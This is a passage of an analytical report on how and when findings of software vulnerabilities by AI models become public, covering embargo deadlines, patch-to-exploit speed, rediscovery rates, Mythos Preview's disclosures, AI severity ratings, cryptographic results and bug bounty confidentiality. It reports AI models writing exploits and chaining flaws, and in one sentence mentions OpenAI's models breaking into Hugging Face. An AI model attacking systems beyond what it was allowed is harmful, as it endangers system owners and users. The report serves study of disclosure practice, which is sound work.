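The lag, measured as usual from the AI-assisted finding to publication, was 81 days. Without the leak it would have been 82. The signs in 2024 came from a human developer, so they don't count towards the lag of an AI finding, but they show that a known problem can go unfixed for two years when nobody can demonstrate an attack.

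On the day of the release, OpenAI credited its model with finding the PHP flaws, so outsiders could check the flaws and connect them with an AI system that same day. Anthropic had taken 12 days to name Mythos Preview as the finder of the FreeBSD flaw.

A shorter deadline would have changed the result far more than the leak did. If Project Zero's future 30-day limit had applied to Calif's report, the details would have come out on 10 September, 41 days before PHP's fix. PHP might have worked faster, but it already had people working on the problem full time, and eventually through weekends and around the clock.

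### Patches that reveal the flaw

A patch shows what the vendor changed, and the change usually points to the mistake. If the source code is private, an attacker can compare the old and new program files instead. This used to take a skilled person days or weeks, which gave users some time to install the update before attacks began.

AI models have shortened the work of turning a patch into an exploit, as Mythos Preview's browser exploits and Calif's FreeBSD exploits showed. Anthropic's tests in June 2026 covered patches for Firefox and Windows. Dusch told Barnes that anyone could now turn a patch, or even a finished program file, into an exploit much faster.

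It makes sense to treat a patch's release as publication when estimating what attackers know, because an attacker with a capable model may need only a few more hours to work out the vulnerability from the patch. Project Zero dropped its separate waiting period after a patch for this reason.

A patch is a poor substitute for the report when dating public evidence of what AI can do. It contains clues to the flaw, but someone still has to reconstruct the attack and publish it before others can learn from it. The reconstruction also won't show that an AI system originally found the flaw.

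Building an exploit from a patch is also a different skill from finding the flaw. The patch shows roughly where the flaw is, and a test that starts with a known security fix doesn't require the model to pick that fix out from ordinary changes. Researchers can publish evidence of this skill much sooner, because they can test models on flaws that vendors have already fixed and don't have to wait for new patches. Public evidence about exploiting known flaws should therefore be more up to date than public evidence about finding new ones.

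PHP2Shell also suggests that a patch does not always give attackers an immediate advantage. The Foundation identified no working exploit in the six hours between Chainguard's release and its own. This is weak evidence, because six hours is short and a private exploit could have gone unnoticed. PHP's developers had to correct the same mistake in many places, so an attacker who studied the changes still had to find a place where the mistake allowed a practical attack.

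A large repair can leave related flaws behind. On 23 October, two days after the PHP2Shell patches, PHP disclosed a flaw in the feature that tracks file uploads and recommended switching the feature off until the next regular release. *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026) describes the planned fix. The next security release came on 19 November and also dealt with an incomplete repair of PHP2Shell (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). The notice came 27 days before the patch, although the patch usually comes first. Dusch considered the upload flaw minor compared with PHP2Shell because an attack required very particular conditions.

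### How often someone else finds the same flaw

The best-known estimates of rediscovery date from 2017, before AI systems were doing this work. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), studied more than 200 zero-day exploits from a private group. They estimated that outsiders found and publicly disclosed about 5.7% of a given stock of vulnerabilities within a year, and less than 1% within 90 days. On average, an exploit and its vulnerability remained useful for 6.9 years.

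Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris reported much higher figures in *Taking Stock* (2017). They examined more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in browsers, the Android operating system and the encryption library OpenSSL, and estimated that someone else independently found 15% to 20% of them within a year. For Android in 2015 and 2016, the share was about 14% within 60 days and 20% within 90 days.

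The two studies disagree partly because they counted different things. RAND counted a flaw only if another party made it public. Herr, Schneier and Morris looked for duplicate reports in the vendors' own records, so they also counted flaws that a second finder reported only to the vendor. Their sample came from popular software that many researchers were searching at once, while RAND's came from people who chose flaws they hoped to keep secret. RAND's figure is closer to how often rediscovery ends an embargo, and the figure from Herr and colleagues is closer to how often someone else finds the same flaw.

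Several signs suggest that rediscovery had become more common by 2026, as Project Zero and Anthropic assumed when they shortened their deadlines. In VulnCheck's 18 cases, maintainers had patched flaws before Anthropic reported them, which shows that a long wait before reporting gives others time to find and fix the same flaws first. Anthropic and AISLE also found the same vulnerability in OpenSSL. Duplicate reports led the Linux kernel project to drop embargoes on AI-found bugs. Two organisations reported the same root cause to PHP on the same day, and a third did so within two weeks.

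None of these gives a rate. VulnCheck's count covers only findings that Anthropic had made public, and it leaves out flaws that a second finder had reported but the maintainer had not yet fixed. The duplicates in Anthropic's ledger don't help, because they repeat the company's own findings. PHP's security team had published 15 CVEs since 1 July and dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicate or impossible to reproduce, but the Foundation did not say how many were duplicates.

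There is no good current estimate of how often someone else discovers an AI-found flaw during its embargo. Producing one would require a set of AI-found flaws with known report dates and a record of every later report of the same flaws, including reports that never led to an advisory. Large vendors and bug bounty platforms probably have such records, but these would still miss an attacker who found the flaw and told nobody.

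The rediscovery rate probably also varies with how similar the searches are. If thousands of people give the same model the same code and similar instructions, they will tend to find the same bugs. A flaw that Calif needed its knowledge of Esser's work to find should be less likely to turn up twice by chance. Yet Chainguard found the PHP issue in one night after hearing only that something was coming. Newer tools may have helped, and the account is Chainguard's own, but it suggests that even a vague warning can help a second finder decide which target is worth the effort.

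This is a possible drawback of Project Zero's early notices, which also show anyone with a capable model where to look. The clue may help little with a product that many finders report on frequently, but it could help a lot with one that people believed AI had already searched thoroughly, as Calif believed about PHP.

### What early breaks do to the average wait

A simple model shows how much rediscovery and leaks could shorten the public's wait. Suppose that an embargo has a deadline T days after the report and that, on any day before then, it has the same chance of breaking. Let r be the rate of breaks per day. The chance that the embargo is still intact after t days is e^(−rt). Adding up this chance over every day until the deadline gives

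expected wait = (1 − e^(−rT)) / r

If r is close to zero, the expected wait is close to T, because almost every embargo lasts until the deadline. If a share p of embargoes breaks within m days, r is −ln(1 − p)/m. If 20% break within 30 days, r is −ln(0.8)/30, or about 0.00744 a day. With a 90-day deadline, 51.2% of embargoes would last the full 90 days, and the expected wait would be 0.488/0.00744, or about 66 days.

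The rates in the next table are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them for current AI findings. The first is RAND's yearly figure. The second is what the rate would be if every rediscovery in the 2017 Android data had led to publication. The third is an invented high rate.

| Assumed rate of breaks | Expected wait with a 90-day deadline | Expected wait with a 30-day deadline | Broken before day 90 |
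|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% a year | 89.4 days | 29.9 days | 1.4% |
| 20% in 90 days | 80.7 days | 28.9 days | 20% |
| 20% a month | 65.6 days | 26.9 days | 48.8% |

At the lowest rate of leaks and other early breaks, cutting the deadline from 90 days to 30 brings publication forward by almost 60 days on average. At the highest rate, the gain is 39 days, because many of the 90-day embargoes would have ended early anyway. Even then, the shorter deadline speeds up publication much more than the early breaks do.

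The formula counts only breaks that make the flaw public, so it leaves out any second finder who stays silent. If others rediscover flaws at the equivalent of 20% a month but only one finder in four publishes, r falls to 0.00186 and the expected wait under a 90-day deadline rises from 66 days to 83. Embargoes would look fairly secure to the public, even though nearly half of the flaws would have a second finder before the deadline.

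PHP2Shell followed this pattern. OpenAI and Wiz both found the problem within 23 days of Calif's first discovery and joined the embargo instead of publishing. That silence is good for users, but an attacker has even more reason to stay silent, so the lack of a public report gives defenders little evidence about who else knows.

The assumption of a constant rate is doubtful too. The PHP embargo held for ten weeks and then failed repeatedly in its last two days, when many distributors had the fix and people were preparing for the release. If most embargoes break near the end, the average time saved will be smaller than the formula suggests. Using one rate for every kind of break also obscures differences in how much the public learns. The leaked CVE numbers revealed that a serious problem existed, but nobody could use them to check it.

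Early publication by others matters more when a finding waits a long time before anyone reports it. Suppose a finding spends 300 days in a review queue and then 90 days under embargo, and other finders may publish it during that time. If the chance that one of them does is 5.7% a year, the expected wait falls only from 390 days to 378. If the chance is 20% a month, it falls to 127 days. The public then learns about the flaw much sooner, but possibly from someone who found it by hand or who did not mention using AI. There would still be no public evidence that an AI system had found it months earlier unless the first finder came forward.

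## Why AI developers hold findings back and why they announce them

No disclosure deadline covers when AI developers tell the public that a model can find serious flaws, or how much they reveal about the results. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability 42 days after its staff started using the model, when maintainers had fixed fewer than 1% of the potential flaws it had found. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but kept nearly all other details secret. Some of the reasons for these choices are well documented, while others are mostly guesses by critics.

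### Mythos Preview, from first use to the first dashboard

Anthropic first let its staff use an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, according to the model's system card, a report on its testing and risks. The company was worried enough to spend 24 hours beforehand checking that the model would not damage internal systems. In tests, the model found and exploited zero-days in major operating systems and browsers. Anthropic concluded that these skills would also help attackers if anyone could use the model, so it gave access only to selected organisations for defensive work. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks, did not require this restriction.

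Anthropic announced the model and Project Glasswing on 7 April. The project had 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), which interviewed Logan Graham, the head of Anthropic's frontier red team, put the number the model could find at "tens of thousands".

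The technical account Anthropic published that day described only a handful of the flaws. Carlini and colleagues wrote that more than 99% of the flaws had no patch yet, so giving details would be irresponsible. They acknowledged that this made some of their claims hard to verify. For several of the undescribed flaws, they published commitment hashes of the supporting documents and promised to release those documents within 135 days of reporting each flaw.

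Glasswing's confidentiality terms let partners share findings with Anthropic but not with other defenders, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*. The terms seem to have covered membership too, because a later version specifically allowed partners to disclose their involvement. Partners evidently still published advisories for their own products, so the terms probably delayed credit for the model more than they delayed news of the flaws.

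Anthropic loosened the terms in May. Quartz, citing Reuters, reported that partners could now share findings, tools and code with regulators, industry groups, open-source maintainers and the public, provided they followed normal disclosure practice. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* links the change to political scrutiny. It quotes a letter from Democratic US Representative Josh Gottheimer, who told Anthropic's chief executive that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about urgent cyber risks.

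Anthropic had begun telling partners about the new terms the week before Gottheimer sent his letter, so the letter cannot have started the change. Earlier criticism may have had more effect. The Next Web reports that financial regulators had been privately pressing for wider sharing, and Anthropic was preparing to brief the Financial Stability Board, an international body, on flaws in financial systems.

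Anthropic published its first dashboard on 22 May, 45 days after the announcement. It had promised a public report within 90 days, by 6 July. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) describes the accompanying update, in which Anthropic said that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Anthropic's own scan of open-source projects found 6,202 of these, so the partners presumably found most of the rest. The outside firms reviewed only open-source findings, so their reviews do not directly support the partners' share.

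Independent testers had to wait longer. On 6 October, 182 days after the announcement, Anthropic expanded a programme that gives qualifying security professionals access to its most capable models, including a newer version of Mythos.

### Reasons for holding findings back

A company's own account of its motives is weak evidence, because it would probably give a respectable reason whatever its real motive. Actions that disadvantage the company and contracts that other people have seen are better evidence.

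The best-supported reason for withholding details of a software flaw is that publishing them could harm users. Anthropic has let some of its disclosure deadlines pass without publishing details, but those flaws were still unfixed, and a company worried about users would be expected to wait.

Fear of misuse led Anthropic to hold back the model as well as its findings. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, name the model's skill at writing exploits as one of the main reasons for its limited release. They were most worried that it could combine separate steps into a complete attack. The commentator thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, defends the decision as a response to a specific danger, but describes OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2 years earlier as a general precaution by a company that did not know what its model could do.

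The restriction cost Anthropic sales, at least at first, which supports the stated motive. But scarcity can also make a product more attractive, and Anthropic had already set a price for participants who used up their free credits. Whatever the motive, the public learned more slowly because outsiders could not rerun the tests.

When Anthropic changed the partners' confidentiality terms, it confirmed that they had existed. It says the partners had asked for the terms, partly because they feared that attackers would target known participants. That explanation is plausible, but the press accounts all rely on Anthropic for it.

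There is direct evidence of government influence over the disclosure of the cryptographic findings. In their joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI acknowledged "close consultation" with the US government over what to disclose and when. They did not say whether officials had asked them to withhold anything they would otherwise have published. Anthropic also discussed Mythos Preview with US officials before April, but nothing public suggests that those talks delayed any report of a software flaw.

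There is less evidence that legal risk leads developers to hold findings back. When Carlini and colleagues searched closed-source browsers and operating systems for vulnerabilities, they worked offline and followed each vendor's bug bounty rules, which can restrict what a finder publishes. But it is only a suspicion that a developer has suppressed a particular finding for fear of a lawsuit.

Two sources describe developers protecting their work from competitors, but neither shows them hiding vulnerabilities from rivals. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* quotes Anthropic saying it could not publish its most direct evidence about how it had made the model so capable because the details were "research-sensitive". Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) describes the three companies sharing information to stop Chinese competitors from extracting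 results from their models.

The joint statement on cryptography is a more ambiguous case, because the companies also withheld their "exact discovery timelines". Protecting users readily explains why they kept the methods secret, but it explains the secrecy about dates less well, since a date reveals little about the weakness. Dates could help competitors and foreign governments estimate how far ahead the unreleased models were.

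### Reasons for announcing them

Anthropic said it announced Mythos Preview to warn defenders before other developers built similar models. Its spending supports this, since it committed up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Many partners had also been using the model for several weeks before the announcement.

Other developers have issued similar warnings. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the signatories of an August open letter expected AI models to carry out more frequent and more complex cyberattacks in the coming months. The letter followed the July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. A company that has just had such an incident has several reasons to talk about defence, so the letter is weaker evidence of its motives than money spent on helping defenders.

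The announcement also served as advertising. Anthropic's page describing the vulnerabilities listed the model's prices and its scores on general coding tests. Tech Brew's *Mythos was built behind closed doors. Now everyone's on notice* describes OpenAI and the French developer Mistral offering equivalent models to organisations that felt left out, including European banks, so there was clearly demand. But there is no evidence that sales determined what Anthropic announced or when.

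Both companies have openly used announcements to influence policy. In April, Anthropic wrote that the new abilities were another reason for the US and its allies to keep "a decisive lead in AI technology". Quartz reported that the US Treasury Secretary and the Federal Reserve chair then met bank chief executives to discuss the risks. In December, the joint statement defended research into breaking cryptography. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) interprets this defense as a reply to people who wanted to restrict such work at US companies.

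There is weaker evidence that companies announce findings to attract investors and recruits. A spectacular result probably helps a company raise money and hire researchers, and its executives must know this, but the motive is only inferred from their incentives. Announcements can move markets. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Bitcoin fell and cybersecurity shares rose during the week of encryption warnings, though this does not show that either company wanted those movements.

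### Whether the April announcement ran ahead of the evidence

The announcement came before the public evidence. Eight days later, VulnCheck found 40 CVE records crediting Anthropic's researchers or collaborators, but it could tie only one, for the FreeBSD flaw, explicitly to Glasswing.

Even the total of 40 flaws overstated the new model's public record, because earlier models must have found 22 of them. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, accounted for 28 of the 40, and it had published those 22 on 24 February, the day Anthropic's staff first received Mythos Preview.

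The count of one was too low, however. VulnCheck attributed all nine records for the cryptography library wolfSSL to Calif, but one of them covers the certificate-forging flaw that Anthropic later presented as Mythos Preview's work. VulnCheck also said the flaws Anthropic had highlighted in OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux were still under embargo, although Anthropic had said in its announcement that maintainers had patched all three. A search based on CVE credits missed some evidence that was already public.

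Anthropic said in its defence that embargoes made it impossible to publish fuller proof in April. The dates support this for individual flaws. Even if the model had found a flaw on its first day and Anthropic had reported it immediately, the 90-day deadline would have fallen on 25 May, 48 days after the announcement. Anthropic could have delayed the announcement, but defenders would then have had less warning.

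Checking had barely begun in April, which explains the missing totals better than the embargo does. Carlini and colleagues could cite only 198 reports that people had reviewed by hand. Developers can publish counts of attempts, false alarms and confirmed findings without revealing where a particular flaw is. Anthropic published some of these totals on 22 May, while most of the flaws were still secret.

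They also showed the model's skill without breaking an embargo. They gave Mythos Preview 100 known Linux vulnerabilities from 2024 and 2025 and asked it to pick out the ones that looked exploitable. It chose 40, then wrote working exploits in more than half of its attempts. Because patches for the two examples they described had existed for over a year, they could publish both attacks in full. Readers could check these attacks, but the attacks only showed that the model could exploit known flaws and didn't test the claim about thousands of new ones.

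Later data support much of that claim. By May, outside reviewers had confirmed just over 90% of the serious candidates they had assessed. Graham's "tens of thousands" is accurate as a count of the candidates on the November dashboard, but not of confirmed flaws.

One well-known result was much worse. Garrity cites a review by Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead maintainer, of five findings that Mythos Preview reported in curl. Three were false positives, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a vulnerability.

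Bad luck alone is an unlikely explanation for any one project. If 90.6% of findings describe real bugs, the chance that two or fewer out of five do is

0.094⁵ + 5(0.906)(0.094⁴) + 10(0.906²)(0.094³) ≈ 0.7%

But Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 projects by May. If each had received five reports, about seven would have had results this poor by chance, and their maintainers would have had more reason than most to write about them. curl's code has also been examined unusually closely, so a model may find little there except false alarms. The case is a good reason not to apply the average to every project, but it does not refute it.

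Sources also disagree about whether Mythos Preview was a sudden advance. Anthropic's system card describes a "striking leap" in the model's hacking ability. *The AI Security Landscape* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic helped to found, instead places the latest models on a long-term trend. A forecast from early 2025 had predicted a score of 87% on a software engineering test by early 2026, and Mythos scored 93%.

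That test is a poor way to settle the question, because a model can't score above 100% and the test measures general programming skill. Anthropic's comparison on Firefox is more relevant. Opus 4.6 had produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced them 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment. Both descriptions could be right, because programming skill may improve steadily until a model can complete an exploit that earlier models almost always failed to finish.

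### Claude's severity ratings

Anthropic's April claim concerned high-severity flaws, but its severity ratings have held up less well than its findings. By the end of August, both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated some of the findings in Anthropic's ledger. Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% of these high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way.

Maintainers downgraded at least 44% of the findings that Claude had rated high or critical. They agreed with at most 51.3/91.5, or 56%, of those ratings. The 56% assumes that Claude had also given a high or critical rating to every finding that maintainers rated that way. If maintainers raised any of Claude's lower ratings, they agreed with a smaller share.

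In May, Claude had rated only 27% of all its open-source candidates as high or critical, and Anthropic sent those that looked most severe for review first. The 91.5% is therefore not the rate at which Claude calls flaws serious. Selecting findings for their high ratings also tends to put too many overrated ones in the sample.

This selection cannot fully explain the gap, because the contractors' 198 reports in April also came from the top of the list. The contractors agreed exactly with 89% of Claude's ratings and were within one level on 98%. They probably judged each flaw much as Claude did, from the code and the demonstration, while maintainers know more about how people use the software. Garrity suspects that Anthropic asked Claude for a generic rating without expert instructions. The ledger does not show the factors behind each score, so outsiders cannot test this.

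Neither the contractors nor the maintainers are neutral. The contractors were working for Anthropic, and a high rating can embarrass a maintainer's project and create urgent work for volunteers. A panel with no connection to either side could settle the matter by rating a random sample.

It is possible to check roughly whether "thousands" of serious flaws survives the maintainers' stricter view. For the 6,202 serious candidates in the May total,

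6,202 × 0.906 × 0.56 ≈ 3,150

The 0.906 is the share of the examined candidates that reviewers had confirmed as real, and the 0.56 is the largest share of Claude's serious ratings that maintainers could have agreed with. The claim therefore holds if the remaining candidates resemble the examined ones, though they may well be worse. But the total would fall below 2,000 only if fewer than a third of the 6,202 were both real and serious.

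When other announcements count high-severity flaws by Claude's ratings, maintainers would probably also rate little more than half of the flaws that prove real as high-severity.

### Why Anthropic published one cryptographic result and withheld another

Software maintainers can usually patch a flaw in their code within weeks, but if the mathematics behind an encryption method has a weakness, everyone who uses the method must replace it. Two sets of results from late 2026 show how much this difference affects publication.

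Anthropic had already published AI-generated attacks on cryptography in July, along with an account of how it produced them. *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (Green, 2026) describes one attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature system, and another on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the standard method for encrypting data.

On 30 November it released four papers about lattice cryptography, which relies on hard problems about grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers expect some of these problems to remain hard even for quantum computers. One paper describes a new quantum attack on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two US standards meant to withstand quantum computers. The other three contain results that support the security of lattice systems, according to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin,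 2026).

The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, had received the results on 16 November. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the attack's running time, leaving out minor factors, as

n^(poly(k) · log n)

Here n is the size of each structured component, k is the number of components, and poly(k) grows as a power of k. If k stays fixed and n increases, the attack's running time grows far more slowly than those of earlier attacks. But the two standards keep n at 256 and increase k to add security, which makes the exponent larger. CIRG estimates that breaking even the smallest versions would take far more than 2^1,000 quantum operations. The attack also needs a large quantum computer, which nobody has.

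Publishing therefore gave attackers nothing they could use, and other researchers could check the proofs. Anthropic released the papers only 14 days after the panel received them, although nobody outside the company knows how long it had already held them. The Ethereum researcher Justin Drake said Anthropic had delayed the release twice, from 25 to 27 November and then to 30 November, according to Basis Desk's *Anthropic Delayed Lattice Papers Twice, Justin Drake Says* (2026), an AI-written summary of an interview.

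The other result concerns cryptography already in use. In the joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found the weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models, and that they had promptly told the US government. They named no algorithms, kept their methods secret and restricted access to the findings. They also said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat and did not affect the new post-quantum standards.

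The lack of a patch is a strong reason for the difference. Under a 90-day deadline, the methods would become public long before most organisations could change their encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI are hurrying to change their own and still don't expect to finish until the first half of 2027. If they wait for everyone else to follow, the details could stay secret for years. They have not said whether or when they will publish them.

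Outsiders therefore have a credible claim but almost no technical detail. CyberScoop notes that neither the companies nor the government has explained whether the weaknesses break any standard or only undermine some of its mathematical assumptions. Still, the evidence is better than an ordinary company announcement because two competitors report the discovery and both are paying to replace their own encryption sooner. On 2 December the US National Security Agency had called on everyone to speed up the change, citing private disclosures from AI companies.

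Secrecy also caused problems. Before the papers came out, rumours spread that an AI system had broken RSA, a widely used encryption method. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* traces the alarm partly to vague social media posts by employees and to researchers who said they had seen the findings. Drake blamed accidental leaks from a group of reviewers that was too large and used Slack, a workplace chat service, instead of an encrypted one. On 2 December officials called for an urgent change of encryption, but they said in a separate statement that day that there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

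The security commentator Paul Walsh (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI encryption scare was a PR stunt. It didn’t break anything*, describes a deliberate campaign and accuses employees of both companies of knowingly causing harm with ominous hints. The Information's account supports his claim that employees dropped hints, but neither source gives evidence that Anthropic planned them. A company seeking publicity would also have had little reason to brief independent cryptographers who could play down the result.

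As Walsh correctly said, the lattice papers broke no encryption in use, but the companies had also found separate weaknesses in current cryptography, which became public four days later in the joint statement. When developers publish results with no practical danger and withhold the dangerous ones, the published record makes their models look less threatening than they are. In this case, the government's warning was a better indication of what the companies had found than the papers were.

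Secrecy is also harder to justify because two companies found the weaknesses separately. If both could do it within months, others may too. The joint statement similarly notes that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. But without a patch, publishing the methods would help attackers immediately and let users do little more than a general warning already does.

### Failed attempts and selective publication

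Companies announce successes far more readily than failures. Suppose one model produces ten working exploits in 20 attempts and another produces ten in 2,000. If their developers publish only the exploits, the two models look equally good, although their success rates are 50% and 0.5%.

The size of the distortion depends on how much more likely a success is to be announced. Let s be the true success rate, a the share of successes that the developer announces and b the share of failures. The success rate in the public record is then

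sa / [sa + (1 − s)b]

As an invented example, if 10% of an AI's hacking attempts succeeded and its developer announced 50% of the successes but only 5% of the failures, the public would see a success rate of about 53%. If the developer announced the same share of successes and failures, the public would see the true rate of 10%.

Schneier and the computer scientist David Lie called the April announcement "a highlight reel" in the essay on Schneier on Security. They wanted laws requiring developers to publish overall performance figures. The "highlight reel" criticism is fair about false alarms, but Carlini and colleagues did report several failures. After several thousand scans of Linux, Mythos Preview had not produced a working attack that could take over a machine remotely. It also failed to turn a flaw in software that runs virtual machines into a working exploit.

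They also gave totals from an internal test in which the model had one try at each of about 7,000 points where outside data enters open-source programs. It caused 595 crashes at the two lowest of five severity levels and took full control of ten targets, or 0.14%. Opus 4.6 had taken full control of none. Someone who read only about the ten successes could easily overestimate how often a single attempt works.

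Costs have the same problem. The run in which the model found its most critical OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but Anthropic had paid just under $20,000 for a thousand runs without knowing which would succeed. Those runs also produced several dozen other findings. The smaller figure is correct for that run but would mislead anyone estimating what an attacker must spend.

Embargoes, by contrast, make the public record understate what a model can do. Carlini and colleagues said that the exploits they could discuss were the simplest ones and did not show the limits of Mythos Preview's abilities. More complex attacks on unpatched browsers and operating systems had to stay secret. So the early public record probably made the model look more reliable than it was, but understated the most difficult attack it could carry out.

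Outside users can correct part of this. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, tested Mythos Preview on its own systems. According to Computing, Cloudflare reported that the model could combine several minor flaws into one attack, a final step that other leading models had failed to complete. It also reported that the model produced many false positives, especially in C and C++ code.

Cloudflare and Anthropic measured different outputs, which explains why their results seem to conflict. Cloudflare's count included speculative, unconfirmed warnings. Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic used a tool that confirms memory errors when a program runs, and they had not yet seen a false positive in their work on FFmpeg, which is written mostly in C.

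If a capable model spends a long time attacking an encryption system and fails, people have slightly more reason to trust that system, and how much more depends on the effort involved. CIRG therefore asked AI developers to report what they had tried, which systems had resisted and how much effort they had spent on each. Anthropic had told the panel that it found no better attack using ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. The model also failed to improve quantum attacks on unstructured lattices, which are less efficient but possibly safer, and CIRG treated that failure as meaningful evidence for their security.

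### How Google and OpenAI compare

OpenAI has also restricted models because of their hacking ability. On the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Axios reported that OpenAI was finishing a similar model and planned to offer it only to a small group of companies. Within ten days, OpenAI had announced GPT-5.4-Cyber and, according to Schneier and Lie, declined to release it to the general public because of its hacking ability. So outsiders had to rely on both companies' accounts of their strongest models.

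The three developers differ more in what they publish about the findings themselves.

| | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First public sign of a finding | A date and hash, for some findings | The product's name, about a week after the report | Usually none |
| Deadline for details | Yes | Yes | No |
| Total of unchecked candidates | Yes, updated regularly | No | For one 30-day period |
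| Share that reviewers confirmed | Yes | No | No |

Google's early notices make a slow repair hard to hide, but they omit how many of Big Sleep's candidate findings Google's experts rejected, so readers cannot estimate the system's error rate. There is little public evidence about why Google publishes less than Anthropic. Google may see no need to prove its claims by publishing more.

OpenAI promptly credited its model with the PHP flaws, but it has not said how many of Codex Security's findings people had confirmed. Anthropic's dashboard has drawn more criticism than either competitor's figures, partly because critics can check more of it. Neither Google nor OpenAI has published enough for anyone to repeat Garrity's comparison of severity ratings on their models, so the lack of a similar embarrassment is weak evidence that those models are accurate.

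## Security firms: client confidentiality, bug bounties and paid early warning

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all publish some information about the flaws their models find. But a security firm that uses AI to test a client's systems normally reports only to the client, and often isn't allowed to tell anyone else. Outsiders see no claim, no patch and no date from which to measure a delay. Many of these firms sell AI tools, however, which gives them a reason to publicise whatever results they can.

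### Penetration tests and contract reviews

A penetration test is an attack that a company orders on its own systems to learn how an intruder could get in. The testers may have to get past firewalls, logins and staff who watch for intruders, which a model doesn't face when it searches source code for flaws. Succeeding in a penetration test is therefore better evidence that an AI system could breach a defended company than finding a flaw in an open-source library.

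Many companies already use AI for penetration testing. The Hacker News' *Quality Isn’t The Main Worry About AI Pentesting* (2026) reports that 55% of 500 leaders surveyed by the security company Intruder said they used it. The survey may overstate adoption because a vendor ran it.

Bugcrowd, which runs penetration tests and bug bounties with outside researchers, makes nondisclosure the default for its Pen Test MAX service, so that "no submissions may be publicly disclosed at any time". Under Bugcrowd's published *Standard Disclosure Terms*, every submission is the client's confidential information unless the client instructs otherwise, and researchers transfer the rights in their results to Bugcrowd. The confidentiality has no end date and covers reports that the client rejects. Researchers may not reveal that a private programme exists, so outsiders cannot count these programmes.

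A client can lift these restrictions, but Bugcrowd's *Code of Conduct* requires "explicit customer permission" before a researcher publishes anything from a private programme. Bugcrowd now also advertises penetration tests by AI agents. If the same rule applies to those tests, their results will also stay private unless the client allows publication.

Firms that check findings for AI developers also hold unpublished results. None of their contracts seems to be public, so it is unclear what they could publish on their own. However, Trail of Bits and Calif have both written about their work in OpenAI's programme. Anthropic has also published totals, which make its reviews much more visible than an ordinary penetration test, whose client has no reason to announce how many flaws the testers found.

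### How many bounty reports become public

A bug bounty programme pays outsiders to report flaws in a company's products or websites. HackerOne, one of the largest platforms, lets each company choose how much researchers may publish. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards*, revised in July 2026, a resolved report becomes public by default within 30 days of a request to publish it, if neither side objects. A company can instead require its approval for every publication, or turn publication off.

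HackerOne's private bug bounty programmes are "subject to strict non-disclosure by default", and the company advises researchers who intend to publish not to join them. HackerOne has a feature for disclosing reports in private programmes, but only other researchers in the same programme can read them, according to Russchen's *Hacktivity Disclosure for Private Programs*.

HackerOne's rules also contain a 180-day "last resort", which is much weaker than a disclosure deadline. The 2019 version, which binreaper's *The Disclosure Gap* (2026) quotes, let a researcher publish if 180 days had passed with the company "unable or unwilling" to give a timeline. The 2026 version applies only if the company has not answered a formal request within 180 days, despite a reminder at least every 30 days, so a company can now keep a report private indefinitely by refusing the request. The programme's own policy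 can also rule out the last resort.

*The Disclosure Gap*, by a pseudonymous researcher who works on five platforms, compares those platforms' terms as of March 2026. Where a platform has separate terms for private programmes, the table shows those.

| Platform | Who must agree to publication | When confidentiality ends |
|---|---|---|
| HackerOne | The company | Never |
| Bugcrowd | The company | Never |
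| Intigriti | The company and Intigriti | Never |
| YesWeHack | No procedure for publication | Never |
| Zerocopter | No procedure for publication | Five years after the agreement ends |

The best available figure for how many bug bounty reports become public predates most AI hacking. *Does Public Disclosure of Vulnerabilities Affect Hacker Participation in Bug Bounty Programs?* (Ahmed, Lee and Deokar, 2023) covers 368 companies with public programmes on a leading platform. Over 80 months, these companies resolved 83,473 reports and published 8,712, or 10.4%. The share for all programmes must be lower if private ones publish almost nothing. For example, it would be 5.2% if private programmes handled half of all reports and published none. There seems to be no equivalent figure for reports produced by AI systems.

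Ahmed and colleagues also found that companies that had disclosed a larger share of past reports later resolved fewer new ones. They suggest that old reports focus hackers' attention on familiar kinds of flaw, and they advise companies that want new discoveries to limit disclosure. The data do not rule out other explanations, such as a company publishing more once its programme has passed its peak.

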